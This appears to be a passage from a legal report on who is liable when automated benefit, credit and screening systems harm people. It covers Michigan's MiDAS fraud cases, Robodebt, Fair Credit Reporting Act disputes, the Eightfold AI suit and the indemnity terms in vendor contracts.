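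A wider review gave a lower rate. In August 2017 the agency reported that it had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, and had reversed about 44,000 of them, or 71% (Michigan Public, 2017, from the Associated Press). These figures count cases, and one person could have several, as Mendyk did with three.

Both rates measure how often a fraud accusation was wrong. They don't show how many people owed nothing, because people can be overpaid without committing fraud. Mendyk admitted reporting her wages incorrectly but said it was an accident. The safest summary is that MiDAS accused about 40,000 people in 22 months, and that the state later withdrew most of the accusations it reviewed.

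### What Michigan changed and what it paid

The first suit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, avoided the state's immunity by asking the federal court to order changes in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's conduct, without seeking damages. The United Auto Workers union, a legal nonprofit called the Sugar Law Center and several accused claimants brought it. In a settlement in early 2017, the agency agreed to suspend collection on the automated findings and to review them. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the settlement as putting in writing practices it had already adopted.

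Michigan's legislature then barred fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer had identified and cut the maximum penalty from 400% of the overpayment to 100%. But Kohl, who ran a legal clinic for claimants, wrote in 2024 that the agency still treated findings as final for people who had missed the 30-day deadline, and that it was still taking wages from some of them.

Claimants sought money from the state in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, filed in Michigan state court in 2015. Michigan allows only six months to bring claims of this kind against the state, and in 2017 the Court of Appeals dismissed the case as late. The Michigan Supreme Court revived it in 2019, ruling that the six months began when the state first took a person's property, not when it sent the fraud notice. The ruling still excluded most of the accused, because it covered only people whose first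 loss came on or after March 9, 2015, six months before the suit.

The other obstacle was that no statute provided for damages when the state violated Michigan's constitution. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that these plaintiffs could recover damages anyway, Michigan Public (2022) reported. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) refers to people "falsely accused by their government", which is more than defendants in private settlements usually concede.

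The lawyers started with about 8,100 possible class members. At final approval in January 2024, the class had about 3,200, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. That is fewer than one in ten of the people MiDAS accused. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reported that the judge congratulated the lawyers on "a 100 percent settlement or better" for those they could represent, given the limits the Supreme Court had set. Some of the others had already received refunds from the state, but they received nothing for an eviction or a bankruptcy that followed.

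### Why the contractors could be sued at all

The third suit, *Cahoo*, targeted the people and companies behind MiDAS. Cahoo, Mendyk, Cole and two others filed it as a proposed class action in federal court in March 2017. The state was immune there, so they sued agency employees individually, along with three companies. FAST Enterprises, a Colorado software firm, configured and coded most of MiDAS. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, managed the project. SAS Institute had a contract for separate fraud-detection software.

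The plaintiffs began with product-liability claims about the quality of the software, including negligent production, breach of warranty and failure to warn. By late 2020 only the due-process claim remained, and SAS was no longer a defendant.

A due-process claim against a private company is difficult because the Constitution restricts governments. The plaintiffs relied on Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while using a state's authority. A private company can be sued under it only if it is a state actor, and doing government work for pay is not enough. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a private school that got nearly all its income from the state was not a state actor when it fired employees.

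Lawson found that FAST and CSG's relationship with the state went well beyond an ordinary contract, and he explained why most fully in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022). The companies' employees worked alongside state employees and used state email addresses. Clayton Tierney, an agency manager, informally supervised both companies. CSG staff led mixed teams of company and state employees, and FAST continually sought the agency's approval for its work. Lawson held that the state had the close connection the law required to the specific conduct the plaintiffs challenged, which was building a system that denied people a hearing.

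The reasoning depends heavily on those working arrangements. A vendor that sells a state its standard subscription and never sends staff to the agency's offices would look much more like the school. Lawson also noted that running unemployment benefits is traditionally a state power. But he had already set aside the rule that treats private companies as state actors when they perform public functions, so that point could only be background support for his conclusion.

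### Who wrote the rules and who wrote the forms

FAST and CSG were possible defendants because they were state actors, much as Workday was because it was a legal agent. The plaintiffs still had to connect their losses to each company. The companies' ties to the agency also gave them a defense, because if state managers supervised all the work, the state could be responsible for all of it.

FAST argued that it had only followed the agency's instructions. The agency had supplied the logic trees, and Tierney testified that the agency alone controlled them. Lawson wrote that the "just following orders" defense had not been respectable since the Second World War. FAST had built the system and agreed to develop the templates for its letters, and it had reasons to question its instructions.

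The case against CSG was closer. CSG had advised the agency to average people's earnings when neither employer nor claimant supplied credible figures, and had urged managers to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". But some of its advice would have protected claimants. It recommended that an examiner review each recommended decision, though examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software. It also wanted the questionnaire to make clear that the subject was fraud and how much money was at stake, but the agency rejected those suggestions. Lawson thought advice alone might not be enough to make CSG answerable, but that managing the project was.

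These rulings seem at odds with CoreLogic's victory, in which the landlord's choices separated the vendor from the harm, because Michigan's agency chose the criteria even more plainly than that landlord did. But in 2020 Lawson was deciding only whether the plaintiffs had standing, which requires a looser link than proximate cause, and he acknowledged that CSG's role might not meet the stricter test. In CoreLogic's case, the Second Circuit was reviewing a verdict, a stage that the claims against MiDAS's contractors never reached.

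For FAST, the unresolved issue was whether its employees had helped draft the wording of the forms. Tierney testified that some had, but two other agency officials testified that no contractor had. Lawson left that question for a jury.

FAST also argued that the plaintiffs could not have been hurt by badly worded questionnaires and notices they said they had never seen. Lawson pointed to records showing that somebody had checked Cahoo's account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud finding, so a jury could infer that she had read the messages. That let the claim about wording proceed but damaged her claim that she had received no notice.

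### When the state takes someone's property

The two agency supervisors still in the case, Sharon Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey, could claim qualified immunity, a defense the companies had not won. It protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier decisions had clearly established. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, had let the due-process claim proceed against agency officials. If MiDAS had cut off benefits without warning, as alleged, any reasonable official would have known from *Goldberg* that this was unlawful.

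Judge Lawson refused to certify a class in December 2020, partly because he thought the individual circumstances differed too much. When the case returned to the Sixth Circuit, only four plaintiffs remained. The evidence showed that none of them had been receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them, and that the state had taken their tax refunds or wages months or years later, after sending notices and offering several levels of appeal. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), two of the three Sixth Circuit judges held that no earlier decision had clearly established that such a procedure was inadequate, and they granted both supervisors immunity.

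The judges criticized MiDAS, saying it made no sense to let a program make findings that depend on a person's intent, or to spread income across weeks. But the majority wrote that "technology has nothing to do with it," and the judges would have decided the case the same way if employees had handled every step.

Judge Alice Batchelder disagreed with the majority about when the plaintiffs lost their property. She thought it happened when the agency found them guilty of fraud and imposed the penalties. Notice and a hearing had to come before that, so in her view the fraud notice came too late. The majority thought the loss happened when the state took money, which meant the fraud notice came before it.

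The majority's position fits better with the notices, which gave people 30 days before the debt became final. But a fraud finding can affect people before any money is taken, which favors Batchelder's position. Cahoo, for example, learned how much she owed from her credit report before anyone had seized anything. Dating the loss from the seizure also had opposite effects in the two Michigan suits. In *Bauserman*, it made some claims recent enough for the claimants to sue. In *Cahoo*, it helped the state, because it meant the notices had gone out before the loss.

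The Sixth Circuit decided only that the law had been unclear, not whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. An official who used similar forms tomorrow could argue that the law is still unclear. But the majority repeated that cutting off current benefits without any process would violate clearly established law.

### Why a wrong answer is not enough

Due process is a right to a fair procedure, so a state could violate the Constitution by seizing people's refunds without telling them why, even if its program identified fraud perfectly. A program that was usually wrong might survive a due process challenge if every accused person got a clear letter and a prompt hearing before losing anything.

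Within that framework, accuracy matters as evidence. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh three factors: the person's interest; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and the value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost. A 93% error rate is strong evidence on the second factor. It helps little against a defendant who had nothing to do with the notices, and in *Cahoo* it could not make up for the lack of precedent.

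The same dispute can arise without fraud software. In April 2024, a court gave preliminary approval to a settlement with workers who said the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had told them to repay pandemic benefits before it resolved their protests and appeals, according to the agency's *Court gives preliminary approval to pandemic-era class action settlement* (2024).

### How the claims against FAST and CSG ended

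The 2023 immunity ruling covered only the supervisors, so the companies still faced a trial, but they settled before it began. The four remaining plaintiffs dropped the suit in the week of January 19, 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*), and settled for $180,000 (InsuranceNewsNet, *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*). FAST's lawyers said the plaintiffs had conceded that the company caused none of the harm, and lawyers for both firms said they would have won at trial. The plaintiffs' lawyers said their clients were pleased.

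No court decided whether either contractor had violated anyone's rights. Lawson's holding that the contractors were state actors remains useful to future plaintiffs, though it is only a trial judge's ruling.

The refusal to certify a class affected the result more than anything the companies proved. It reduced a case about tens of thousands of people to four whose circumstances complicated their claims, including two who had admitted fraud in agreements with the agency during their bankruptcies. Another claimant, Suzette Heathcote, tried to join in 2021 and revive the class action, but the Sixth Circuit agreed with Lawson that she was too late. Her lawyer had known of her claim for four years and had been "willing to sit back" while others pursued it.

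### Idaho, Arkansas and Tennessee

Plaintiffs in three other states asked courts to stop or correct a benefits system. They did not need to sue a vendor, because state immunity does not prevent a federal court from ordering state officials to follow federal law in the future, and only the state can change its notices and hearings.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho, whose Medicaid program gives each of them a yearly budget for care. Medicaid is the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes. Around 2011 many budgets fell sharply, and the state's notices did not explain why. When the plaintiffs asked how the new figures were calculated, the state called its formula a trade secret. Federal judge Lynn Winmill barred the cuts while the case continued, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2015.

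In 2016 Judge Winmill ruled that Idaho's formula itself violated due process. The state had discarded most of its records as unreliable and built the formula on the rest, and the results were too arbitrary to justify taking away people's care. Idaho agreed in a settlement to develop a new method. Of the American cases, this one came closest to a ruling against software for being wrong, but the ruling also relied heavily on the inadequate notices and the lack of a workable appeal, since a fair appeal might have caught the formula's mistakes.

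*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* concerned a different kind of notice, the kind state law requires an agency to give the public so that people can comment on a proposed rule. Until 2016, Arkansas nurses used their own judgment to set the hours of home care that disabled people received. The state then adopted a tool that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours, and many lost hours although their health had not improved. The department's notice had not mentioned the change to the new tool. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the department from using the tool on the plaintiffs.

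The Arkansas litigation also uncovered mistakes by an outside company. The software had left out some problems caused by diabetes and had mishandled cerebral palsy. The plaintiffs did not need to bring what looks like a straightforward case against the vendor, because the legal flaw they proved would have existed even if the code had been perfect. The remedy was to make the state start again, which it did, and it later adopted a different assessment tool.

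The consulting firm Deloitte built the system that Tennessee's Medicaid program uses to decide who qualifies. In 2020, families who had lost coverage filed a class action, *A.M.C. v. Smith*, against the program's director, not Deloitte. After a trial, Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled in August 2024 that the state had violated the Medicaid Act and due process. The system had loaded wrong information, put people in the wrong households and failed to consider every category under which someone might qualify. The state had also denied hearings to people who were entitled to them.

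The court made these findings after a trial, so they are firmer than anything a court said about MiDAS's contractors. They bind the state but do not address whether Deloitte performed its contract badly or owed the families anything. In January 2024, advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the firm's Medicaid software. By then Michigan had hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS, at an estimated cost of $78 million.

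### Robodebt

Australia made a mistake similar to Michigan's income spreading, and its government paid far more. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, its welfare department compared the income recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. It spread the annual figure evenly over two-week periods and demanded repayment from people who seemed to have earned too much, unless they could prove otherwise. But the law based each payment on what a person actually earned in that period, so an average could not establish that a casual worker with irregular shifts owed anything.

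The government conceded the point in November 2019, in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case over her own debt. It then promised to refund hundreds of thousands of people. A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, added A$112 million in compensation for the time people had gone without their money. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 and called Robodebt a "shameful chapter". The settlement, refunds and cancelled debts were together worth about A$1.8 billion. The government did not admit legal liability.

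A public inquiry reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging did not fit the law. Murphy had not had that evidence, and class members sought to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

The Australian claimants had a simpler argument than the Americans. They argued that the government had no right to keep money it had collected for debts it could not prove, so they had to show only that the calculation was flawed, not that a letter was unclear or late. The department had designed the calculation itself, so there was also no question of whether a contractor was a state actor.

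## Who is liable when the data behind the decision is wrong?

Robodebt's victims could win by showing that a calculation was wrong. Americans rejected by a private company because of a wrong record have a comparable claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The Act gives separate duties to three kinds of company. The reporting company, usually the screening vendor, must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and must investigate when someone disputes an entry. The data source, which the Act calls a furnisher, must not supply information it knows is wrong, but individuals can sue it only for mishandling a dispute passed on by a reporting company. The deployer must tell people when it rejects them because of a report.

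Ordinary negligence law adds little to the Act's protections. The law firm Duane Morris describes a suit against the credit bureau Equifax in which a federal judge let claims under the Act continue but struck out the negligence claim, because the plaintiffs could not identify a duty of care that Equifax owed them. The Act also blocks many negligence and defamation suits over reported information, unless the company acted with malice or meant to cause injury. People with a wrong record therefore depend mostly on the Act's procedures, some of which they have to start themselves.

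### Another man's burglary

Kevin Moore is an invented applicant for a warehouse job. A different Kevin Moore, eleven years older, has a burglary conviction, and the county court's record of it is correct. A data broker copies the record without the birth date. A vendor then searches the broker's data by name and puts the conviction in the applicant's background report.

The employer's duties begin before the search, when it must get Moore's written permission and tell him in a separate document that it may obtain a report. The vendor's duty of accuracy applies as soon as it prepares the report, without any action by Moore. But the Act requires only reasonable procedures, so a vendor that compared birth dates and was misled by a court clerk's typing error might have complied even though its report was false. Matching only a common name is much harder to defend. Because this is a job report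 containing a damaging public record, the vendor must also either notify Moore that it is sending the record or keep strict procedures to ensure that the record is complete and up to date.

If the employer wants to refuse Moore because of the report, it must first give him a copy and a summary of his rights. His best chance is to show his date of birth then, while the job is still open. But the Act sets no fixed waiting period and does not oblige the employer to believe him. *Class action accuses HR-Revolution of inaccurate employee background reporting* (Romero, 2026) describes a suit by a woman who says that a report listed the same charges twice and that she had to leave the same day. An employer that acts this quickly leaves no time for anyone to point out a mistake.

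After refusing Moore, the employer must send a second notice that names the vendor, states that the vendor did not make the decision, and explains that he can get a free copy of his file within 60 days and dispute its contents. Landlords and insurers have to send only this second notice, so Marisol Garcia, the invented tenant with someone else's eviction in her file, would have learned of the error after losing the apartment. Most courts have also held that individuals cannot sue if this notice is missing, which leaves enforcement to government agencies.

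Moore has to dispute the conviction with the vendor, which then has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if he sends more information in the meantime. The vendor must tell the broker about the dispute within five business days and delete anything it cannot verify. Moore has to ask the vendor to send any correction to the employer, and the employer does not have to reopen the job.

Moore might reasonably complain to the broker instead, since it dropped the birth date. That would not give him a right to sue the broker under the furnisher rules, because the dispute would not have come through a reporting company. Even if it had, the broker might check the court file and reply, correctly, that the conviction is real, when Moore's complaint is that it belongs to somebody else. The vendor cannot always rely on such an answer. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), a case about fraudulent credit cards,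 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that a reporting company may have to look beyond what its source tells it.

The furnisher rules fit lenders better, because a bank holds the records of its own accounts. In *Panchenko v. Comenity Capital Bank*, a case in the Northern District of California, a man who moved to the United States from Ukraine in April 2023 found that his credit score was already badly damaged. He says an identity thief had opened credit cards in his name, including one underwritten by Comenity, which reported the unpaid debt to the three national credit bureaus. He sued the bank after his disputes failed. The judge decided part of the case on summary judgment and left the rest open.

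If the vendor was careless, Moore can recover the losses he can prove, such as wages from the warehouse job. If it broke the Act willfully, which includes recklessly, he can instead choose statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 without proving a loss, and a court can add punitive damages. A class action can make these small claims worth bringing, since 100,000 people with the same claim could together be owed between $10 million and $100 million.

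### How much harm a person needs before suing

The Supreme Court limited those class actions in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). In 2011, a Nissan dealership in California refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report marked him as a possible match for a Treasury Department list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, had compared only first and last names with the list. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million.

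The Supreme Court held, five to four, that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people with the false alert in their files could sue TransUnion over accuracy in federal court. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to businesses during the seven months that the case covered, and the Court compared that to defamation, an injury that courts have long recognized. The plaintiffs had not shown that any business received the other 6,332 people's alerts in that period. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion, compared those alerts to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion would send them to someone was not enough to support a claim for damages.

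Moore could sue under this rule because the vendor sent the burglary record to his employer. He probably could have sued even if the employer had ignored the record and hired him, because the injury comes from telling someone else something false and damaging. But if he had ordered his own file and found the conviction before anyone else saw it, he would have had a legal right to a correction but probably no federal claim for damages.

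Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that Congress gave each person a right to have their file handled carefully, and that violating this right was injury enough. He also predicted that the ruling would move such claims into state courts, which do not have to follow the federal limits on standing. He has been partly right, at least in California. SHRM's *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement*, written by two employment lawyers, describes *Askins v. CRST Expedited*, in which a worker said his employer ran background checks without the proper disclosure and permission forms. In June 2026 the state appeals court in San Francisco let him sue without showing a concrete injury, because it read the $100 minimum as an alternative to proving a loss. Another California appeals court had required concrete injury in 2022, so the state's trial courts now have conflicting precedents.

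### What federal agencies can do

A government agency can challenge bad procedures directly because it doesn't need to have been injured itself. In October 2023 the Federal Trade Commission and the CFPB sued the tenant-screening company TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions and its parent company. They alleged that the screening company reported sealed eviction cases, gave wrong or incomplete outcomes, and listed a single case several times, which could make a tenant with one dispute look like a habitual defaulter. They also alleged that it failed to tell people who asked for their files which outside companies had supplied the records. Someone who doesn't know where an error came from can get it removed from one vendor's report and then find it in another's.

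TransUnion settled immediately for $15 million, made up of $11 million for tenants and a $4 million penalty. The company had to improve its procedures but did not admit the allegations, so the settlement produced no finding about what counts as a reasonable procedure. It still indicates what the agencies thought a tenant-screening vendor should check, which is whether a record is sealed, how the case ended, and whether the same case is already in the file.

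The CFPB also sued Experian, another national bureau, in January 2025 over its investigations, accusing it of uncritically accepting furnishers' answers when people disputed entries in their credit files. Most of the argument since then has been about deadlines. The CFPB has three years to sue, and Orrick's *District court grants partial CFPB win in credit reporting case* (2025) reports that a judge counted them from when the agency knew of a violation or should have discovered it. The judge first dismissed claims as too late. In October 2025 he let the agency pursue its argument that both sides had mistakenly left Experian out of an agreement to pause the deadline, according to Orrick's *District court allows CFPB’s amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025). Neither ruling decided whether Experian's investigations were inadequate.

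### Carmen Arroyo and her son's file

A person can dispute a record only after finding out what it is. Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail, who had a brain injury, was refused an apartment because of a pending shoplifting charge, and she spent months trying to get his report from CoreLogic. CoreLogic defeated both her credit-reporting claim and the separate housing claim.

According to the Second Circuit, Arroyo sent CoreLogic an incomplete request form in June 2016, with a copy of the court certificate that made her Mikhail's conservator. The certificate stated that it was invalid without an impressed seal, and no seal was visible on the copy. CoreLogic's letter asking her to get in touch came back undelivered. When she called in September, the company asked for a power of attorney, which her son could not give. A lawyer told her that her conservatorship gave her broader rights than a power of attorney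 would, and she repeated this to CoreLogic on November 1. Two weeks later, the company agreed to accept the certificate if the seal was visible. She sent another copy the next day, again without a visible seal, and did not respond to three calls about it.

Judge Bryant held CoreLogic liable for the period from June to November. Its written policies overlooked people who cannot sign a power of attorney, and in her view a company could not avoid its duty to disclose a file by asking for a document that could not exist. She found the violation willful and awarded $1,000 in statutory damages and $3,000 in punitive damages, but nothing for actual loss. Nobody had shown that Arroyo would have sent a valid certificate sooner, or that the delay had kept her son out of the apartment.

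In February 2026 the Second Circuit reversed the award. The Act entitles a person to their file only after they supply "proper identification", which protects people from strangers who want to read their records. The court treated this as a condition that Arroyo had to meet before CoreLogic owed her anything. She could have won by showing that CoreLogic's mistaken demand stopped her from meeting it. But her second copy had no visible seal, even though CoreLogic had told her exactly what was wrong with the first, so the court found she could not show this.

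The evidence supports that conclusion, although the rule is hard on people who receive bad instructions. Someone whom a vendor misdirects for four months may give up, and then she cannot prove what she would have sent. A federal regulation requires some reporting companies to explain what further documents a person needs, but Arroyo's lawyers raised it too late and acknowledged that individuals might not be able to sue under it. The court also rejected her claims that CoreLogic had discriminated against disabled people, partly because no other conservator had ever asked the company for a file.

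Arroyo did win on standing, which could help other plaintiffs. CoreLogic had argued that any harm from the delay was speculative, but the court found that an earlier report would have let her get the Pennsylvania charge dismissed sooner. A late file can therefore be enough of an injury to sue over, at least if the person could have used it sooner.

### When Section 230 protects a data company

Data companies sometimes argue that they only pass on what courts and other agencies publish. Section 230, a 1996 law, gives that argument some force because it prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Under this law, a person defamed in an online comment usually has to sue the commenter instead of the website.

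*Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022) tested how far the law protects sellers of public records. Public Data, the company behind a background-search website, collected criminal, court, driving and other records, put them in its own format and sold access to them. Three men brought claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and one of them said an inaccurate report had cost him a job. A trial judge in Virginia held that Section 230 barred the whole suit, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed.

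The appeals court held that a claim treats a company as a publisher only if it seeks to hold the company liable for sharing information with others and depends on something improper in the content. Two of the claims did not meet this test. One alleged that Public Data refused to give people copies of their own files, and the other that it sold employment reports without getting the required assurances from employers. A company can break both duties while selling accurate records, so Section 230 did not protect Public Data from these claims.

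The remaining claims did concern content, because the plaintiffs said the reports were inaccurate or incomplete. But they also alleged that Public Data had removed details of criminal charges, including how cases ended, and had written its own misleading summaries. If so, Public Data had helped create the inaccuracy and could not attribute it to the courts. Because the Fourth Circuit was ruling on the pleadings, it assumed these allegations were true. It did not decide whether Public Data was a reporting company.

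The defense reasonably replies that publishers have always shortened and summarized other people's material. Section 230 would protect very little if every edit removed a website's protection. The Fourth Circuit addressed this by asking whether the edit contributed to what made the information unlawful. Correcting the spelling in a court record would not, but shortening "charged with burglary, case dismissed" to "burglary" would.

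In Moore's case, the broker would have a plausible Section 230 defense to an accuracy claim if the county had published the conviction without a birth date and the broker had copied the entry unchanged. That defense would be much weaker if the broker had removed the birth date itself. *Henderson* did not involve a vendor that matched a correct record to the wrong person, but the court would probably treat that match as the vendor's own statement, since the county never said the applicant was a burglar. Even with a good defense on accuracy, the broker would have to show Moore his file if it counted as a reporting company.

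### Is an AI-made profile a consumer report?

All of these duties depend on the product being a consumer report. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two job applicants in California, say in a proposed class action that the profiles Eightfold AI sells qualify. Eightfold's software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success in a job. Kistler and Bhaumik filed the suit on January 20, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026).

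The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* alleges that Eightfold combines an application with information from the employer and from outside sources, including social media profiles, location data and online tracking. Eightfold has advertised that it holds profiles of more than a billion people. The plaintiffs say that its model uses this material to infer things applicants never told the employer, and that recruiters usually look only at the people it ranks highly. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) gives "team player" and "introvert" as examples of the labels the plaintiffs describe. The plaintiffs say they had no chance to see or correct any of this information.

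The Act's definitions are broad. A consumer report is any communication by a reporting company that bears on matters such as a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, if someone uses it, or expects to use it, to help decide whether that person is eligible for a job. A reporting company is one that regularly engages, for a fee, in "assembling or evaluating" information about people to supply such reports. A score that predicts how someone will perform at work seems to fit the definition of a report quite easily. It is harder to say whether Eightfold assembles or evaluates information in the required sense.

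The answer could depend on where the information comes from. An employer that reads its own applicants' resumes is not a reporting company, and software that only reads them for the employer looks like the employer's tool. In 2024 the CFPB said in guidance that a company could be covered if it generated scores using data from other employers or public sources, or if it collected data about people to train its algorithm. The training data criterion would bring in far more vendors. The agency withdrew the guidance in 2025, which removed an official opinion that the plaintiffs could cite but did not change the Act.

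Eightfold denies collecting data in the way the plaintiffs describe. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) quotes a company statement that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* quotes the company as saying that "they do not scrape social media and the like". If the evidence supports this, the plaintiffs will have to rely on the data that came from other customers or on the training argument.

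Eightfold may also rely on an exclusion for reports that contain information "solely as to transactions or experiences" between the person and the company making the report. An applicant who submits a resume through Eightfold's software has arguably dealt with Eightfold. But because of the word "solely," the exclusion would not cover a profile that also drew on a customer's records or a public website.

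Courts have reached different results in earlier cases about online profiles. In *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015), a federal judge in San Jose dismissed a claim that LinkedIn's search for job references produced consumer reports, partly because users had supplied their employment histories themselves so that others could see them. In 2021, a federal judge in Minnesota refused to dismiss a claim against MyLife, a people-search website. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, a man looking for work found that a search for his name led to a MyLife page stating that he had arrest or criminal records. Eightfold falls between these two cases because its customers receive assessments based partly on what applicants submitted and, if the plaintiffs are right, partly on other information.

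*The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion article in the trade publication TechTarget, argues that courts should not stretch an old law to cover software, and that "responsibility follows control, not code". That argument works better against a discrimination claim, where the employer's control over the decision matters, than against this one. The Act has always applied to companies that do not make the decision, and it even requires employers to tell applicants that those companies did not make it. The article is more convincing when it stresses that the law concerns businesses that compile and sell reports, because that returns the dispute to what Eightfold collects.

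Eightfold moved the case from state court to federal court and asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss it. She heard arguments on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote about the case around the end of that month. The plaintiffs' theory does not require proof that the scores were biased, so they avoid the statistical work that Workday's challengers face. But if they cannot show that Eightfold sent employers something false or misleading, they may not meet the harm requirement in *Ramirez*. If the judge found that they lacked standing, she would have to return the suit to state court rather than end it. The plaintiffs filed in Contra Costa County, which is in the appellate district that decided *Askins*.

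Even if the plaintiffs win on coverage, large damages would require a willful violation. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company does not act recklessly if it follows a mistaken but reasonable reading of the Act. Eightfold can point out that no appeals court has ruled on AI-made profiles and that the only official guidance against its position is no longer in effect.

### When the record is accurate

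Suppose the burglary conviction is Moore's own, is fifteen years old, and was reported correctly by the vendor. If he disputes it, the vendor will check the court file, confirm the conviction and keep it in his report. He can add a short statement explaining his side. The employer must give him the notices, but it can then refuse him because of the conviction, and the Act does not require it to consider how old he was at the time or what he has done since.

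The Act restricts a few accurate records. Reporting companies generally cannot include arrests more than seven years old that did not lead to a conviction, unless the report is for a job paying $75,000 or more. Convictions have no time limit. Several appeals courts also treat a technically correct entry as inaccurate if it is seriously misleading, such as a charge listed without its dismissal. These rules govern what a report may contain, but the employer or landlord decides how much weight to give it. They helped CoreLogic in its housing case by allowing it to report Mikhail's charge.

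Scores raise the same problem. Marisol Garcia could have made her vendor prove that the hospital debt was hers, but not that it predicted anything about her rent. The Act also lets reporting companies leave risk scores and similar predictors out of the files they disclose, so if Kistler and Bhaumik win, applicants might be entitled to get the data Eightfold held about them, but not their scores, from Eightfold. They might still see their scores if employers had to give them a copy of the report before rejecting them. An applicant could then correct a wrong job title, but she would struggle to prove that a prediction of 2 out of 5 was inaccurate, because no one had hired her yet.

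Discrimination law fills this gap only when the practice disadvantages a protected group. A formula might mark down everyone who had changed jobs three times in five years, and do so equally across race, sex, age and disability. An applicant whose work history was recorded correctly would then ordinarily have no claim under either law, however poorly the formula predicted job performance.

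## Who ends up paying after a judgment or settlement?

An applicant with a valid claim collects from whichever company she sued, but a contract may require someone else to reimburse that company, or an insurer may pay on its behalf. Suppose Marisol Garcia, the invented tenant with the hospital debt, won $50,000 from her landlord because the vendor's formula was discriminatory. The landlord would have to pay her and would then want the money back from the vendor.

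The defendant that paid Garcia could ask for indemnity, which shifts the whole loss to the vendor, or for contribution, which makes the vendor pay a share in proportion to its fault. Garcia keeps her $50,000 in either case.

### What vendors' contracts promise their customers

Inhabit is a property-software group whose products include a tenant-screening service called ScreeningOne. Its terms, updated in August (Inhabit, 2026), contain a warranty disclaimer, which means landlords receive the software "as is", with no promise that it will be accurate. The terms also contain a liability cap, which limits what Inhabit can owe a customer, for all claims together, to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If Garcia's landlord paid $12,000 a year for screening, it could recover at most $12,000 of its $50,000, and only after proving that Inhabit had broken the contract. The terms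 don't cap what the landlord might owe Inhabit.

The indemnity clauses also favor Inhabit. The company will defend a landlord against claims that the software infringes someone's intellectual property, but not against discrimination claims. A landlord that uses Inhabit's AI features must indemnify the company against any claim related to that use, including claims that arise from relying on the output without checking it. Inhabit promises to reduce the likelihood of discriminatory output, but the cap applies to that promise too. The terms define AI broadly enough to include software that produces recommendations, so the landlord's duty to indemnify might cover claims over a tenant score, but probably not over a simple search of court records.

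TransUnion's agreement for SmartMove, its screening service, also protects its data providers. The agreement limits a landlord's remedy to a corrected report or a refund, and screenings start at $25. The landlord must indemnify TransUnion and the data providers for losses connected with the landlord's use of public records, and the providers can enforce that promise themselves. If a provider's eviction record named the wrong person and the landlord relied on it, the contract would make the landlord cover the provider's costs.

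Workday gives some customers more protection. Its *Universal Main Subscription Agreement* (2025) with the city of Chandler, Arizona, has a similar 12-month cap and the same narrow indemnity for intellectual property. But if Workday breaches the agreement, the city can count settlements and legal fees that result directly from the breach as damages, up to the cap. Workday also promises to comply with the law in performing the contract, so if a court held that its tools had discriminated, the city could argue that Workday had broken that promise. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, willful misconduct or fraud.

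The standard terms for customers who buy through a reseller lack the clause on settlements. They also require the customer to indemnify Workday against claims arising from the customer's own content, which Chandler's contract does not. Large or careful buyers can evidently negotiate these terms.

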